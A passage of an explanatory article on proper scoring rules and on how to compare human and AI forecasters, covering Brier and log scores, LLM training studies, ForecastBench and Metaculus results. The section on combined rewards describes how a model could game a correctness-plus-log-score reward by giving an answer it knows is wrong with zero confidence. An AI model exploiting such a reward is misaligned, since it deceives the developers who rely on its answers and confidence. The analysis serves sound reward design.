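The rain forecasters show such a disagreement. The table also includes the spherical score, the bounded score that put Steady just ahead of Bold:

| Forecaster | Brier score | Log score | Spherical score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated | 0.160 | 0.500 | 0.175 |
| Fifth forecaster (0.73 and 0.27) | 0.197 | 0.583 | 0.222 |
| Overconfident | 0.196 | 0.929 | 0.198 |
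| Constant | 0.250 | 0.693 | 0.293 |
| Shrunken | 0.493 | 2.554 | 0.497 |

Overconfident has a better Brier score than Constant but a worse log score. On the "likely" days, when the chance of rain is 0.8, Overconfident forecasts 0.99 and Constant forecasts 0.5.

When Overconfident forecasts 0.99 and it rains, its penalty is almost zero under either score, while Constant's is 0.25 under the Brier score and 0.69 under the log score. When it stays dry, Overconfident's penalty is 0.98 under the Brier score and 4.6 under the log score. Compared with Constant, one such mistake cancels the gains from about 2.9 correct forecasts under the Brier score and 5.7 under the log score. Overconfident makes four correct forecasts for every mistake, so it beats Constant on the Brier score but not on the log score.

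Even if Overconfident had given probabilities of 1 and 0, its Brier score would have been 0.2, still better than Constant's, but its log score would have been infinite. Its log score would be worse than Constant's if its probabilities were more extreme than about 0.96 and 0.04.

Disagreements like this come mostly from probabilities near 0 or 1. If the true chance is between 0.2 and 0.8, the log score penalizes a small error two to three times as heavily as the Brier score does. This ratio is nearly constant, so the two scores will usually rank forecasters the same way. If the true chance is 0.01, the log score penalizes the error about 50 times as heavily.

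### The case for the log score

One argument for the log score is that it determines how fast a bettor who follows the forecasts gains or loses money. Suppose a bookmaker pays double on "rain" and double on "dry", and every day a bettor splits all their money between the two in proportion to a forecaster's probabilities. Each day multiplies the money by twice the probability given to what happened, so on average its logarithm grows by ln 2 minus the log score. With Constant's forecasts the bettor breaks even. With Calibrated's the money grows by about 21% a day, and with Overconfident's it shrinks by about 21% a day, even though Overconfident gives the actual outcome the higher probability on 80% of days. A single forecast of 0 for something that then happened would lose the bettor everything.

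This is a good reason to use the log score when gains and losses compound. It doesn't apply to someone who always stakes one dollar a day. That person would gain 59 cents a day with Overconfident's forecasts and 36 cents with Calibrated's.

The log score divided by ln 2 is the average number of bits per day needed to record the weather using the most efficient code based on the forecasts. This is 0.72 bits for Calibrated, 1 for Constant and 1.34 for Overconfident. A code based on Overconfident's forecasts therefore needs more bits than ignoring all forecasts and using one bit a day for "wet" or "dry".

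With more than two outcomes, the log score has a further advantage. Bickel (2007) explains in *Some Comparisons among Quadratic, Spherical, and Logarithmic Scoring Rules* that it is the only proper score that depends solely on the probability given to what happened. Suppose two students assign probabilities to the four possible answers to an exam question. Ann gives 0.5 to the right answer and 0.5 to one wrong answer. Ben gives 0.4 to the right answer and 0.2 to each of the others. Lower is better on both scores. On Brier's original score, which adds up the squared errors for all the answers, Ann gets 0.50 and Ben gets 0.48, so Ben does better although he gave the right answer a lower probability. On the log score, Ann does better, with 0.69 to Ben's 0.92.

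Bickel compared the Brier and log scores on five years of exams taken by 1,030 Stanford students. Over a whole exam of 15 questions, the two scores ranked the students almost identically, with a correlation of 0.991. On single questions, some students' ranks changed a lot. On one question, a tenth of the students would have dropped in rank under the Brier score by a number of places equal to at least 21% of the class. The students knew they would be marked by the log score, so they may have answered more cautiously than they would have under the Brier score.

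Gneiting and Raftery note that atmospheric scientists have argued for scores that also depend on the probabilities given to outcomes that didn't happen, so that forecasts get credit for near misses. This makes sense for temperatures but not for exam answers. For yes/no events this issue doesn't arise, because the probability of one outcome determines the probability of the other.

Bickel's other argument concerns forecasters who are paid according to their score. Risk-averse forecasters can make their pay more predictable by moving their reports towards one half. When Bickel scaled the scores so that a correct forecast made with certainty paid the same under each score, as did a fifty-fifty forecast, the log score generally distorted reports the least, despite its unlimited penalty. But when the payments were small compared with the risks the forecaster was willing to take, the distortion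 was less than 0.04 under every score.

### The case for the Brier score

The Brier score on a single case is at most 1, so one very bad forecast has a limited effect on a comparison. Suppose a clerk enters 0 instead of Calibrated's 0.8 on one wet day out of the hundred. Calibrated's Brier score rises from 0.16 to 0.17, but its log score becomes infinite, which puts it behind even Shrunken.

*Measuring Forecasting Skill from Text* (2020), a study of how good forecasters explain their predictions, found that forecasts of exactly 0 or 1 were "not uncommon" in its data. The study used the Brier score; a log score would have required changing those forecasts first.

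Limiting the penalty can also make the log score improper. *AlphaBet* (2026), which trains language models to forecast events, considers a version in which any probability below 0.001 for the actual outcome counts as 0.001. Under this rule, a forecaster who believes that an event has a chance of 0.0005 gets the best expected score by reporting 0, because the penalty is the same if the event happens and the score is slightly better if it doesn't. Evaluators can remove this tiny gain by raising every report below 0.001 to 0.001 and lowering every report above 0.999 to 0.999 before scoring, whatever the outcome. The score is then proper again, though not strictly proper.

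Another argument rests on the Brier score's equal penalties for overestimates and underestimates of the same size. *Contrasting Probabilistic Scoring Rules* (2011) compares the Brier score with other scores on this property. If the true chance is 0.1, reports of 0.05 and 0.15 each add 0.0025 to the expected Brier score. Under the log score, the report of 0.05 adds 0.021 and the report of 0.15 adds 0.011.

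The economist Reinhard Selten turned this symmetry into a formal argument. He wanted to compare how well competing theories predict the results of experiments, and Selten (1998), in *Axiomatic Characterization of the Quadratic Scoring Rule*, proves that four requirements are enough to single out the Brier score, apart from its scale:

- Relabelling the outcomes doesn't change the score.
- Adding an outcome with a forecast probability of zero doesn't change the score of the others.
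- Honest reports have the best expected score.
- Predicting with theory A when theory B is true costs as much as predicting with B when A is true.

The last requirement, which Selten calls neutrality, is the symmetry in Savage's result for yes/no events, and the log score does not satisfy it. If one theory gives an event a probability of 0.1 and another gives it 0.001, wrongly using the second worsens the log score by 0.37 on average, compared with 0.10 for wrongly using the first. Neutrality is attractive when comparing scientific theories, because without it the penalty for using the wrong theory depends on which of the two is wrong. It is much less attractive when forecasting rare disasters such as dam failures.

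### When the true chance is 10%

Jewson (2004), in *The problem with the Brier score*, gives an example that he thinks should end the use of the Brier score. An event has a 10% chance. One forecaster says 0 and another says 25%. Jewson calls the forecast of 0 "a disaster", because it rules out something that happens one time in ten, and considers 25% not so bad. But the forecast of 0 has the better expected Brier score, 0.1 against 0.1125, because it is only 10 percentage points from the true probability and 25% is 15 points away. He suggests that people judge such errors by the ratio between probabilities, not the difference.

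Under the log score, 25% gets 0.40 and 0 gets infinity. The result doesn't depend entirely on the infinite penalty, since 25% also beats every report below about 2.3%. (Jewson says that 25% wins in every sample, which isn't quite right. If the event never happens, the forecast of 0 gets a perfect log score. Over ten independent cases the chance of that is 35%, but over fifty it is only 0.5%.)

In the example, an honest forecast of 10% has the best expected Brier score, at 0.09, which doesn't support Jewson's claim that the score encourages people to say 0. But the score gives them very little incentive to distinguish an unlikely event from an impossible one. Saying 0 worsens the expected score by only 0.01, and for an event with a chance of one in a thousand, by only one millionth.

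Which of the two forecasts is more useful depends on the user's decision threshold. If the risk is 10%, someone with a threshold of 5% should take precautions, and would do so after a forecast of 25% but not after a forecast of 0. Someone with a threshold of 20% should do nothing, but the 25% forecast would lead them to take precautions. Jewson was writing for people who don't yet know what decisions they will face. His intuition is right if those decisions might involve easy precautions against serious harm, but the Brier score's ranking is reasonable if they will mostly involve moderate thresholds.

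### One language model trained with five scores

Developers also use proper scores as rewards when training forecasting models. In theory, every strictly proper score rewards the same honest forecasts most. But training stops long before a model is perfect, so the choice of score could affect which mistakes remain.

Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, tested this by training the language model GPT-OSS-120B with five different scores. Each time, they used 7,076 yes/no questions about news events, such as whether US inflation would reach 4%, and gave the model only news from before a cutoff date. The model made eight forecasts per question, and the training made forecasts more likely if they scored better than the average of the eight. They then tested each version on another 965 questions, with five forecasts per question.

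Besides the log, Brier and spherical scores, they used two from the beta family. Like the Brier score, a beta score adds up the losses of users with different decision thresholds, but it gives each threshold c a weight proportional to

c^(α−1) × (1 − c)^(β−1).

When α and β both equal 1, all thresholds count equally and the result is the Brier score multiplied by a constant. Beta(2,8), with α = 2 and β = 8, gives most weight to thresholds around 0.125, so it suits users who worry about unlikely events. Beta(8,8) concentrates the weight near 0.5.

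| Score used in training | Brier score | Log score | AUC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brier | 0.1648 | 0.5185 | 0.751 | 0.057 |
| Log | 0.1653 | 0.5132 | 0.741 | 0.043 |
| Beta(2,8) | 0.1677 | 0.5223 | 0.737 | 0.045 |
| Spherical | 0.1680 | 0.5273 | 0.735 | 0.054 |
| Beta(8,8) | 0.1731 | 0.5536 | 0.737 | 0.095 |
| None (untrained model) | 0.1861 | 0.5585 | 0.725 | 0.110 |

Training with the Brier score lowered the model's Brier score by 0.0213, and training with the log score lowered it by 0.0208. The choice between these two scores mattered far less for this measure than training with a proper score at all. Training with Beta(8,8), however, achieved only about 60% of the improvement and left the model almost as badly calibrated as before. A likely reason is that only 28.5% of the test questions resolved "Yes", so many good forecasts were far from the thresholds near 0.5 that Beta(8,8)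 emphasises.

The main comparison has only one training run per score, and results vary by chance between runs, so Turtel and colleagues trained the model three more times with each score. The log-trained models had a better average Brier score, at 0.1651 against 0.1662, and the average AUC was identical. The apparent advantages of Brier training in the table were therefore probably due to chance. Log training again gave better calibration on average, with an ECE of 0.043 against 0.066, although one of the three log-trained models was worse calibrated than one of the Brier-trained ones.

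Turtel and colleagues also split the improvement over the untrained model into three parts. Bias is a tendency to give probabilities that are too high or too low overall. Information is the variation in the forecasts that goes with the outcomes, and noise is the variation that doesn't. In the main comparison, both kinds of training reduced the Brier score by about 10% according to this analysis, but in different ways:

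| Score used in training | From less bias | From less noise | From more information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log | 6.1% | 2.6% | 1.3% |
| Brier | 5.8% | 0.4% | 3.7% |

In the repeated runs, the forecasts again had more information after Brier training and less noise after log training. If the difference is real, it matters when someone combines several forecasts, because doing so cancels out part of the noise. When Turtel and colleagues took the median of the five forecasts for each question, the Brier-trained model's score improved from 0.1648 to 0.1610, and the log-trained model's from 0.1653 to 0.1627. Log training might then be better for users who ask the model once, and Brier training for those who combine several answers. But the division into bias, noise and information relies on a statistical model of how forecasts arise, and the medians come from a single run of each kind of training.

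### When the model also chooses the answer

The choice of score can matter more when developers reward a model both for answering a question correctly and for stating an honest confidence in its answer. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) shows that the Brier score is safe for this purpose and the log score isn't. Suppose the model gets 1 point for a correct answer, minus the score of its stated confidence. If its answer has a chance p of being right and it says so, the expected reward with the Brier score is p − p(1 − p) = p², so better answers always earn more. With the log score it is

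p + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p),

which falls as p rises from 0 to about 0.27. A model whose best answer had a 50% chance of being right would expect −0.19. It could get 0 by giving an answer it knew to be wrong and stating a confidence of 0, and this would pay better than any honest attempt with less than about a 65% chance of success. The fault lies in adding the two rewards together, so it doesn't affect a model that only forecasts yes/no events.

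Some scores combine features of both. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) examines a reward of c for a correct answer with confidence c, and c + ln(1 − c) for a wrong one. This reward is strictly proper. It behaves like half the Brier score at low confidence and like the log score at high confidence, so the penalty is unlimited only for being certain of a wrong answer.

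### Which errors cost most

Evaluators can choose between the scores for a particular use if they know which errors do the most harm. The log score suits cases where ruling out something that then happens would be ruinous, as for an insurer or someone who reinvests all their winnings. The Brier score suits users who act at moderate probabilities and face limited losses, and it also suits records that may contain mistakes. Evaluators should choose before they see the results, and those who use the log score should tell forecasters in advance how they will score forecasts of 0 and 1.

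If evaluators don't know how people will use the forecasts, they can calculate both scores. *WorldReasoner* (2026), a test of forecasting by AI agents, calculates both. When the scores rank two forecasters differently, the cause is often a few very confident forecasts that turned out wrong. Evaluators can check whether each came from a typing error, bad luck or habitual overconfidence.

For training, it is unclear whether the pattern that Turtel and colleagues found holds for other models and other kinds of questions. They used the same training settings for every score, although settings that suit one score may not suit another. The trained models' answers also averaged 454 tokens (word fragments) after log training and 1,089 after Brier training, so some of the differences in results may come from how long the models reasoned. A convincing replication would tune the settings separately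 for each score and train several models, with several runs of each.

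## What a difference between two scores shows about two forecasters

A Brier score of 0.19 doesn't by itself show whether a forecaster is any good, because the score also depends on how predictable the events were. Comparing two forecasters on the same questions removes most of this problem, but the difference between their scores may still be due to chance. Chance matters more than many reports of AI systems beating people suggest.

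### Why a raw score has no fixed meaning

*On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models* compares three populations in which the event happens half the time. In the first, every case has a true chance of 0.5. In the second, the true chances are spread evenly from 0 to 1. In the third, every case is certain to go one way or the other. A forecaster who knows each true chance q and reports it has an expected score equal to the average of q(1 − q), which is

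- 0.25 in the first population
- 1/2 − 1/3 = 0.167 in the second
- 0 in the third.

All three forecasters are perfect in the sense that nobody could expect to do better. A forecaster would need luck to score 0.19 in the first population, while the same score would be decent in the second and a clear failure in the third. Adding random errors of up to 10 percentage points to the forecasts in the second population raises the expected score only to 0.17, which is still far better than the expected score of the perfect forecasts in the first.

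The Brier skill score divides by the score from always forecasting the base rate. That doesn't make the results comparable here, because the base rate is 0.5 in all three populations. The perfect forecaster in the first population has a skill of zero. *Interpreting the skill score form of forecast performance metrics* criticises skill scores partly because they express an improvement as a share of what perfect foresight would achieve, which is often more than any forecaster could achieve.

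When two forecasters answer the same questions, q(1 − q) is the same for both, so it cancels when we subtract one score from the other. The difference then estimates how much closer one forecaster's probabilities were to the true chances. We can also compare a forecaster with a simple reference, such as the base rate or the price in a prediction market, where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens. This shows whether the forecaster improves on a prediction that was freely available.

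### Paired differences and sample size

In the rain example, Calibrated says 0.8 or 0.2, and these are the true probabilities of rain. A second forecaster, Cautious, says 0.7 and 0.3 on the same days. Cautious is always off by 0.1, so the true gap between their Brier scores is 0.1², or 0.01. When the more likely outcome happens, Calibrated scores 0.04 and Cautious scores 0.09, which puts Calibrated ahead by 0.05. When it doesn't, Calibrated scores 0.64 and Cautious scores 0.49, which puts Calibrated behind by 0.15. The more likely outcome happens on four days out of five, so these paired differences average 0.01, with a standard deviation of 0.08.

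To have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap with the usual two-sided 5% test, an evaluator needs about

7.85 × (standard deviation of the differences ÷ gap)²

independent questions. (The 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)², from the normal distribution.) For Calibrated and Cautious this is about 500 days. If they had forecast different days, the evaluator would have to compare two averages of raw scores, which vary much more from day to day, and would need about 6,500 days from each of them.

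*Foresight Arena* (Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, 2026) gives a formula for the standard deviation of the difference between two forecasters' Brier scores on a single question. It is twice the distance between their forecasts, multiplied by √(q(1 − q)), where q is the true chance of the event. For forecasts 0.1 apart, this is 0.08 if the chance is 0.8 and 0.1 if it is 0.5. With a standard deviation of 0.1, detecting a gap of 0.01 between the forecasters' average scores takes about 785 questions, and halving the gap quadruples that number. The models that Turtel and colleagues trained with the Brier and log scores differed by 0.0005, which was far too small a difference to confirm with their 965 test questions.

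Nechepurenko and Shuvalov designed a contest in which AI agents try to beat the prices on the prediction market Polymarket. They assume the agents' forecasts typically differ from the price by 15 percentage points, and they use a one-sided test, which needs fewer questions. Even so, detecting an advantage of 0.02 takes about 350 questions, and 0.01 takes about 1,400. In a simulated contest of about 350 questions, three agents that based their forecasts on the true chances finished 0.003 to 0.005 ahead of the market, but none of these leads was statistically significant.

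All these numbers are based on the assumption that the questions are independent. If twenty questions depend on the result of one election, a surprising result can affect the scores on all of them, and together they may provide little more evidence about the forecasters than one question would.

Evaluators often measure the uncertainty with a bootstrap. They draw questions at random from the original set, allowing repeats, until the new set is the same size, and then calculate the average paired difference. They repeat this thousands of times and report the range of the middle 95% of results. If the range includes zero, the data are compatible with no difference. When questions come in linked groups, evaluators should draw whole groups instead of single questions, or the range will be too narrow.

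### Six language models on Polymarket questions

Li, Li and Cong (2026), in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, applied these methods to 3,000 yes/no questions from Polymarket. Six language models saw only the text of each question, with no news and no market price. About half the questions resolved before 2025, when a model might have learned the answers in training. On the others, which resolved from the end of June 2025, the results were:

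| Model | Brier score | Improvement on the base rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.183 | 0.033 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.186 | 0.030 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.189 | 0.028 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.192 | 0.024 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.210 | 0.006 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.234 | −0.018 |

A forecaster who always gave the base rate would have scored about 0.216. The base rate came from the same questions it was scored on, which gave it an unfair advantage, but with 1,500 questions that advantage is only about 0.0001.

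Opus 4.1 did better than the newer Opus 4.6, although the 95% intervals for their scores overlap (0.173 to 0.193 for Opus 4.1 and 0.181 to 0.203 for Opus 4.6). The interval for their paired difference of 0.009 excludes zero. Pairing can detect a difference despite the overlap because many of the same questions were hard for both models. Li and colleagues didn't use paired differences to compare models with the base rate. They checked only whether the base rate's score lay inside the model's own interval, so a paired test might change their verdict that Qwen2.5 32B was no better than the base rate.

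Li and colleagues call the later questions "post-cutoff", but by their own table this is strictly true of only one Claude model, Opus 4.1, whose training data ended in March 2025. Sonnet 4.6's training data ran until January 2026 and may include some of the answers. This probably didn't matter much, since Opus 4.1 had the best score.

Scores varied more between topics than between the Claude models. Opus 4.1 scored 0.123 on weather and 0.205 on sports. Such differences come partly from how predictable each topic is, so two models tested on different mixes of questions could easily be ranked in the wrong order.

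The study tests older models working from memory, so it is weak evidence about the best current systems, which search the news and often combine forecasts from several models. It also doesn't compare the models with market prices or human forecasters, so it can't show how much of the possible improvement the models achieved.

### ForecastBench and the Brier Index

The Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench is the best-known comparison between AI systems and people, but it has no shared questions on which to pair their scores. Its human standard comes from superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier geopolitical tournaments, who made their forecasts in July 2024. Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds explain in *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* that the latest AI systems have answered none of the same questions, so the benchmark has to adjust every score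 for question difficulty.

Half of each round consists of "market questions" from prediction markets and forecasting sites. The rest are "dataset questions", generated from sources such as share prices and economic statistics. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, a pseudonymous analysis based on the benchmark's public code, sets out the adjustment for market questions:

1. Take the squared error of the market price on the day the forecasts were due. This is the question's difficulty.
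2. Subtract it from the forecaster's squared error, and average the results over the forecaster's questions.
3. Add the average difficulty of all the market questions, which puts the result back on the scale of a Brier score.

The superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.0830 on the 57 market questions from their round that had resolved by August 2026. The market's score on the same questions was 0.1003, a difference of −0.0173. Adding the questions' average difficulty, 0.0769, to this difference gives the superforecasters an adjusted score of 0.0596.

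ForecastBench then converts this to the Brier Index, on which higher is better:

Brier Index = (1 − √Brier score) × 100%.

On the index, the superforecasters' Brier score of 0.0596 becomes 75.6%. Of the rain forecasters, Constant gets 50%, Overconfident 56% and Calibrated 60%. Calibrated's hit rate is 80%, so the index is not the percentage of correct calls. Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds introduced the index in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret* because few people can judge whether a gap of 0.017 in squared probabilities is large.

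ForecastBench first described its index as strictly proper, and corrected this in March 2026 after readers objected. For a single question the index is 1 minus the absolute error, which rewards forecasters for reporting more extreme probabilities than they believe. This incentive weakens quickly as the number of questions grows. With ten independent questions that each have a 70% chance, the best report is very close to 70%. ForecastBench averages the adjusted Brier score over hundreds of questions before converting it to the index, so systems rank in the same order on both.

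Index values from different dates also aren't comparable, which is a bigger practical problem. The superforecasters' index on market questions fell from 80.3% in April 2026 to 75.6% in August, although their forecasts hadn't changed. Dominus traces the fall to step 3, because the average difficulty had risen by 37% as new questions resolved. The adjusted difference stayed at −0.0173, so it is the better number to quote.

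The adjustment also assumes that a forecaster's advantage over the market doesn't depend on how hard the question is. Dominus found that when the market's squared error rises by 0.1, the average forecaster's rises by only about 0.067, so the adjustment makes most forecasters look better than they are on hard questions. This effect happens to be small for the superforecasters' mix of questions, about 0.0006.

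### Likely parity in July 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported in July 2026 that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. The top system, from the company Cassi AI, searches for news, combines several models' forecasts and uses another model to produce the final number. Comparing its overall score, which covers both kinds of question, with the superforecasters' gave a one-sided p-value of 0.41. If the two were equally accurate, chance would produce a gap at least this large in the same direction 41% of the time. On market questions alone, it ranked above the superforecasters, which no AI system had done before.

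A p-value of 0.41 doesn't show that the two are equally accurate, because a small sample can give a high p-value even when there is a real gap. Dominus's intervals, which cover only the market questions, give a better idea of what the data can rule out:

| Forecaster | Lead over the market price (Brier score) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Cassi AI's system | 0.0220 | 0.0055 to 0.0403 |
| Superforecasters | 0.0173 | 0.0016 to 0.0354 |

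The system is ahead by about 0.005, but each lead is uncertain by about 0.017 in either direction, which is about as large as the superforecasters' overall lead over the best AI systems at the beginning of 2026. The results are good evidence that the large gap of earlier years has closed. They don't show which side is now slightly better, and the Forecasting Research Institute calls them more consistent with parity than with AI being ahead.

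### Objections to the comparison

Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' forecasts, replied within weeks. *Not So Fast* objects that the AI systems keep improving while the human forecasts used for comparison date from 2024. The superforecasters also worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, although research on superforecasting found that teams do better than individuals. The company's earlier article, *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*, says that the superforecasters had to answer many questions in little time, and that AI developers now know which data series the dataset questions come from and can prepare for them.

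These are good reasons to read the result as parity with superforecasters under the conditions of 2024, not with the best that a team of them could do today. By contrast, a commenter on Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* thought it unfair to the model to compare it alone with the median of a crowd of superforecasters, since the median is usually more accurate than any one member. This objection is weaker for a system that combines several models.

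Good Judgment's other main objection is that AI systems may simply copy market prices. ForecastBench gives forecasters the market price from ten days before the forecasts are due, and the forecasts of one older model, GPT-4.5, correlated at 0.994 with those prices. Dominus found that ForecastBench's own models did much better in runs with the price than in runs without it. Their typical index on market questions was 68.1% with the price and 51.5% without, barely better than always saying 50%.

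Someone who submitted the displayed market price unchanged would have scored about 70.9% in August. Three-quarters of the leaderboard entries scored no better than that. The superforecasters scored 4.7 points higher and Cassi AI's system 5.7 points higher, so copying the price can't explain either result. The superforecasters also saw the prices, and some mentioned them in their reasoning. On these questions, ForecastBench therefore mostly measures how much a forecaster can add to a market price, a useful but narrower skill than forecasting from scratch.

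Dominus also tested 527 entries individually and found that 442 did significantly worse than the market, while none did significantly better after a correction for running so many tests. The article describes the market price used in the test as the one forecasters "were shown", but it was the price on the due date, which was ten days newer and more accurate. Entries that only copied the displayed price would therefore tend to do worse than the market.

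Without the correction, Cassi AI's system and the superforecasters both beat the market. Dominus thinks it is fair to test these two without it because other people had already singled them out. This reasoning works for the superforecasters, who were the human standard from the start. It is less convincing for Cassi AI's system, because the Forecasting Research Institute had singled it out for its high score on largely the same questions, and the top score among hundreds of systems usually reflects luck as well as skill.

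The Forecasting Research Institute planned to collect new forecasts from superforecasters in the fall of 2026. No results had appeared by early December.

### Professionals against bots on Metaculus

Good Judgment contrasted ForecastBench with Metaculus, a site where professional forecasters answer new questions each season. The professionals had beaten AI bots there "by a large margin", but that margin has since almost disappeared.

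Metaculus described its method in a report on the spring 2026 tournament. Ten professionals and the bots answered 99 of the same questions. For the bot team, Metaculus chose the ten bots that had done best on other questions, so luck on the shared questions couldn't get a bot into the team. It combined the forecasts within each team, by taking the median for yes/no questions, and gave the bots

100 × ln(bots' probability ÷ professionals' probability)

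for each question, using the probabilities given to what actually happened. This is 100 times the paired difference in log scores, with the sign set so that positive numbers favour the bots.

| Season | Bots' average score against the professionals |
|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
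| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

A score of −1.25 means that where the professionals gave the actual outcome 50%, the bots typically gave it about 49.4%. The 95% interval ran from −4.87 to 2.37. The professionals did better on 64% of the questions, but the bots often won by wider margins, so counting only wins would have made the professionals' lead look much larger than it was.

*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, December 1, 2026) reports that the professionals were ahead by 0.26 points in the summer, with a two-sided p-value of 0.935. The p-value is high because the average difference happened to be close to zero, and it is not stronger evidence of equality than the spring result. If Wilson used the same kind of test as in the spring, the gap and p-value imply an uncertainty of roughly 6 points in either direction, which is more than in the spring.

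The spring interval implies that the differences had a standard deviation of about 18 points. By the sample-size formula, 99 questions can therefore reliably detect only a gap of about 5 points or more. That precision was enough in the second quarter of 2025, when the bots were 20 points behind. Reliably detecting a true gap of 1.25 points would take about 1,650 shared questions, or about 17 seasons at the present rate.

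Individual results still favour people somewhat. In the summer, professionals took the top four places and six of the top ten in a combined ranking, down from nine of the top ten in the spring. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.1 points in the summer, much worse than the team of ten, so "AI forecasters" as a group are far behind the professionals. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that in another Metaculus contest, the summer's Metaculus Cup, bots held first place and five of the top ten places on August 20. De Neufville works with a company that makes one of the competing systems.

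Alexander wrote in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (November 2026) that AI forecasters "now equal or beat top human performance" on traditional forecasting questions. ForecastBench and Metaculus, which use different people, questions and scores, both support "equal" for the best systems, but neither has shown that AI beats the best human teams. Both have mostly tested questions that resolve within months, so they provide less evidence about longer-term forecasts.

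### Prizes for coming first

The comparisons so far assume that the forecasts are honest. A proper score encourages honesty in forecasters who want the best expected score, but not necessarily in those who want to finish first. MacKay (2025), in *Who has the best probabilities?*, describes tournaments in the mathematics department at York in which everyone submits probabilities for each football match of a World Cup or European Championship. If only the winner of such a contest received a prize, submitting honest probabilities would often be a poor strategy.

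Suppose eleven people forecast 25 independent events, the best Brier score wins a prize, and all of them correctly believe that each event has a 70% chance. If everyone says 70%, they all tie and each has a one in eleven chance of the prize, about 9%. If one of them instead says 80% every time, that person's expected Brier score worsens from 0.21 to 0.22. But the exaggerator beats all ten honest forecasters whenever at least 19 of the 25 events happen, which has a 34% chance. Exaggerating therefore nearly quadruples the chance of winning, and the added risk of finishing last doesn't matter because second place wins nothing either.

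In *Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters* (2007), Lichtendahl and Winkler found that forecasters who care about beating their rivals should typically report more extreme probabilities than they believe. The winner of a contest with one prize may therefore be someone who exaggerated and got lucky, and the published probabilities may be too extreme to take at face value.

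Asking more questions reduces the problem because luck matters less. With 1,000 such events, someone who said 80% throughout would almost never win against honest rivals. But even then, a very small exaggeration can improve a forecaster's chance of winning if the rivals are nearly equal, because it separates the forecaster's score from theirs while barely worsening the score the forecaster can expect.

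Organisers can avoid the problem by paying every forecaster in proportion to their score, at least if the forecasters care only about their average winnings. If there has to be a single prize, they can use a lottery proposed by Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (2023). With two forecasters, each question is worth one point, and a forecaster's chance of getting it is

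½ + ½ × (rival's squared error − own squared error).

A forecaster who scores 0.04 on a question when the rival scores 0.09 has a 52.5% chance of winning that question's point. The forecaster with the most points wins the prize. The chance of winning each point rises linearly as the forecaster's own Brier score falls, so an honest report gives the best chance of every point. Honest reporting also gives the best chance of winning the contest, provided that learning the outcome of one event wouldn't change anyone's beliefs about the others. Awarding points by lottery adds luck, so a less accurate forecaster will often win a short contest, but the chance that the most accurate forecaster wins approaches certainty as the number of questions grows.
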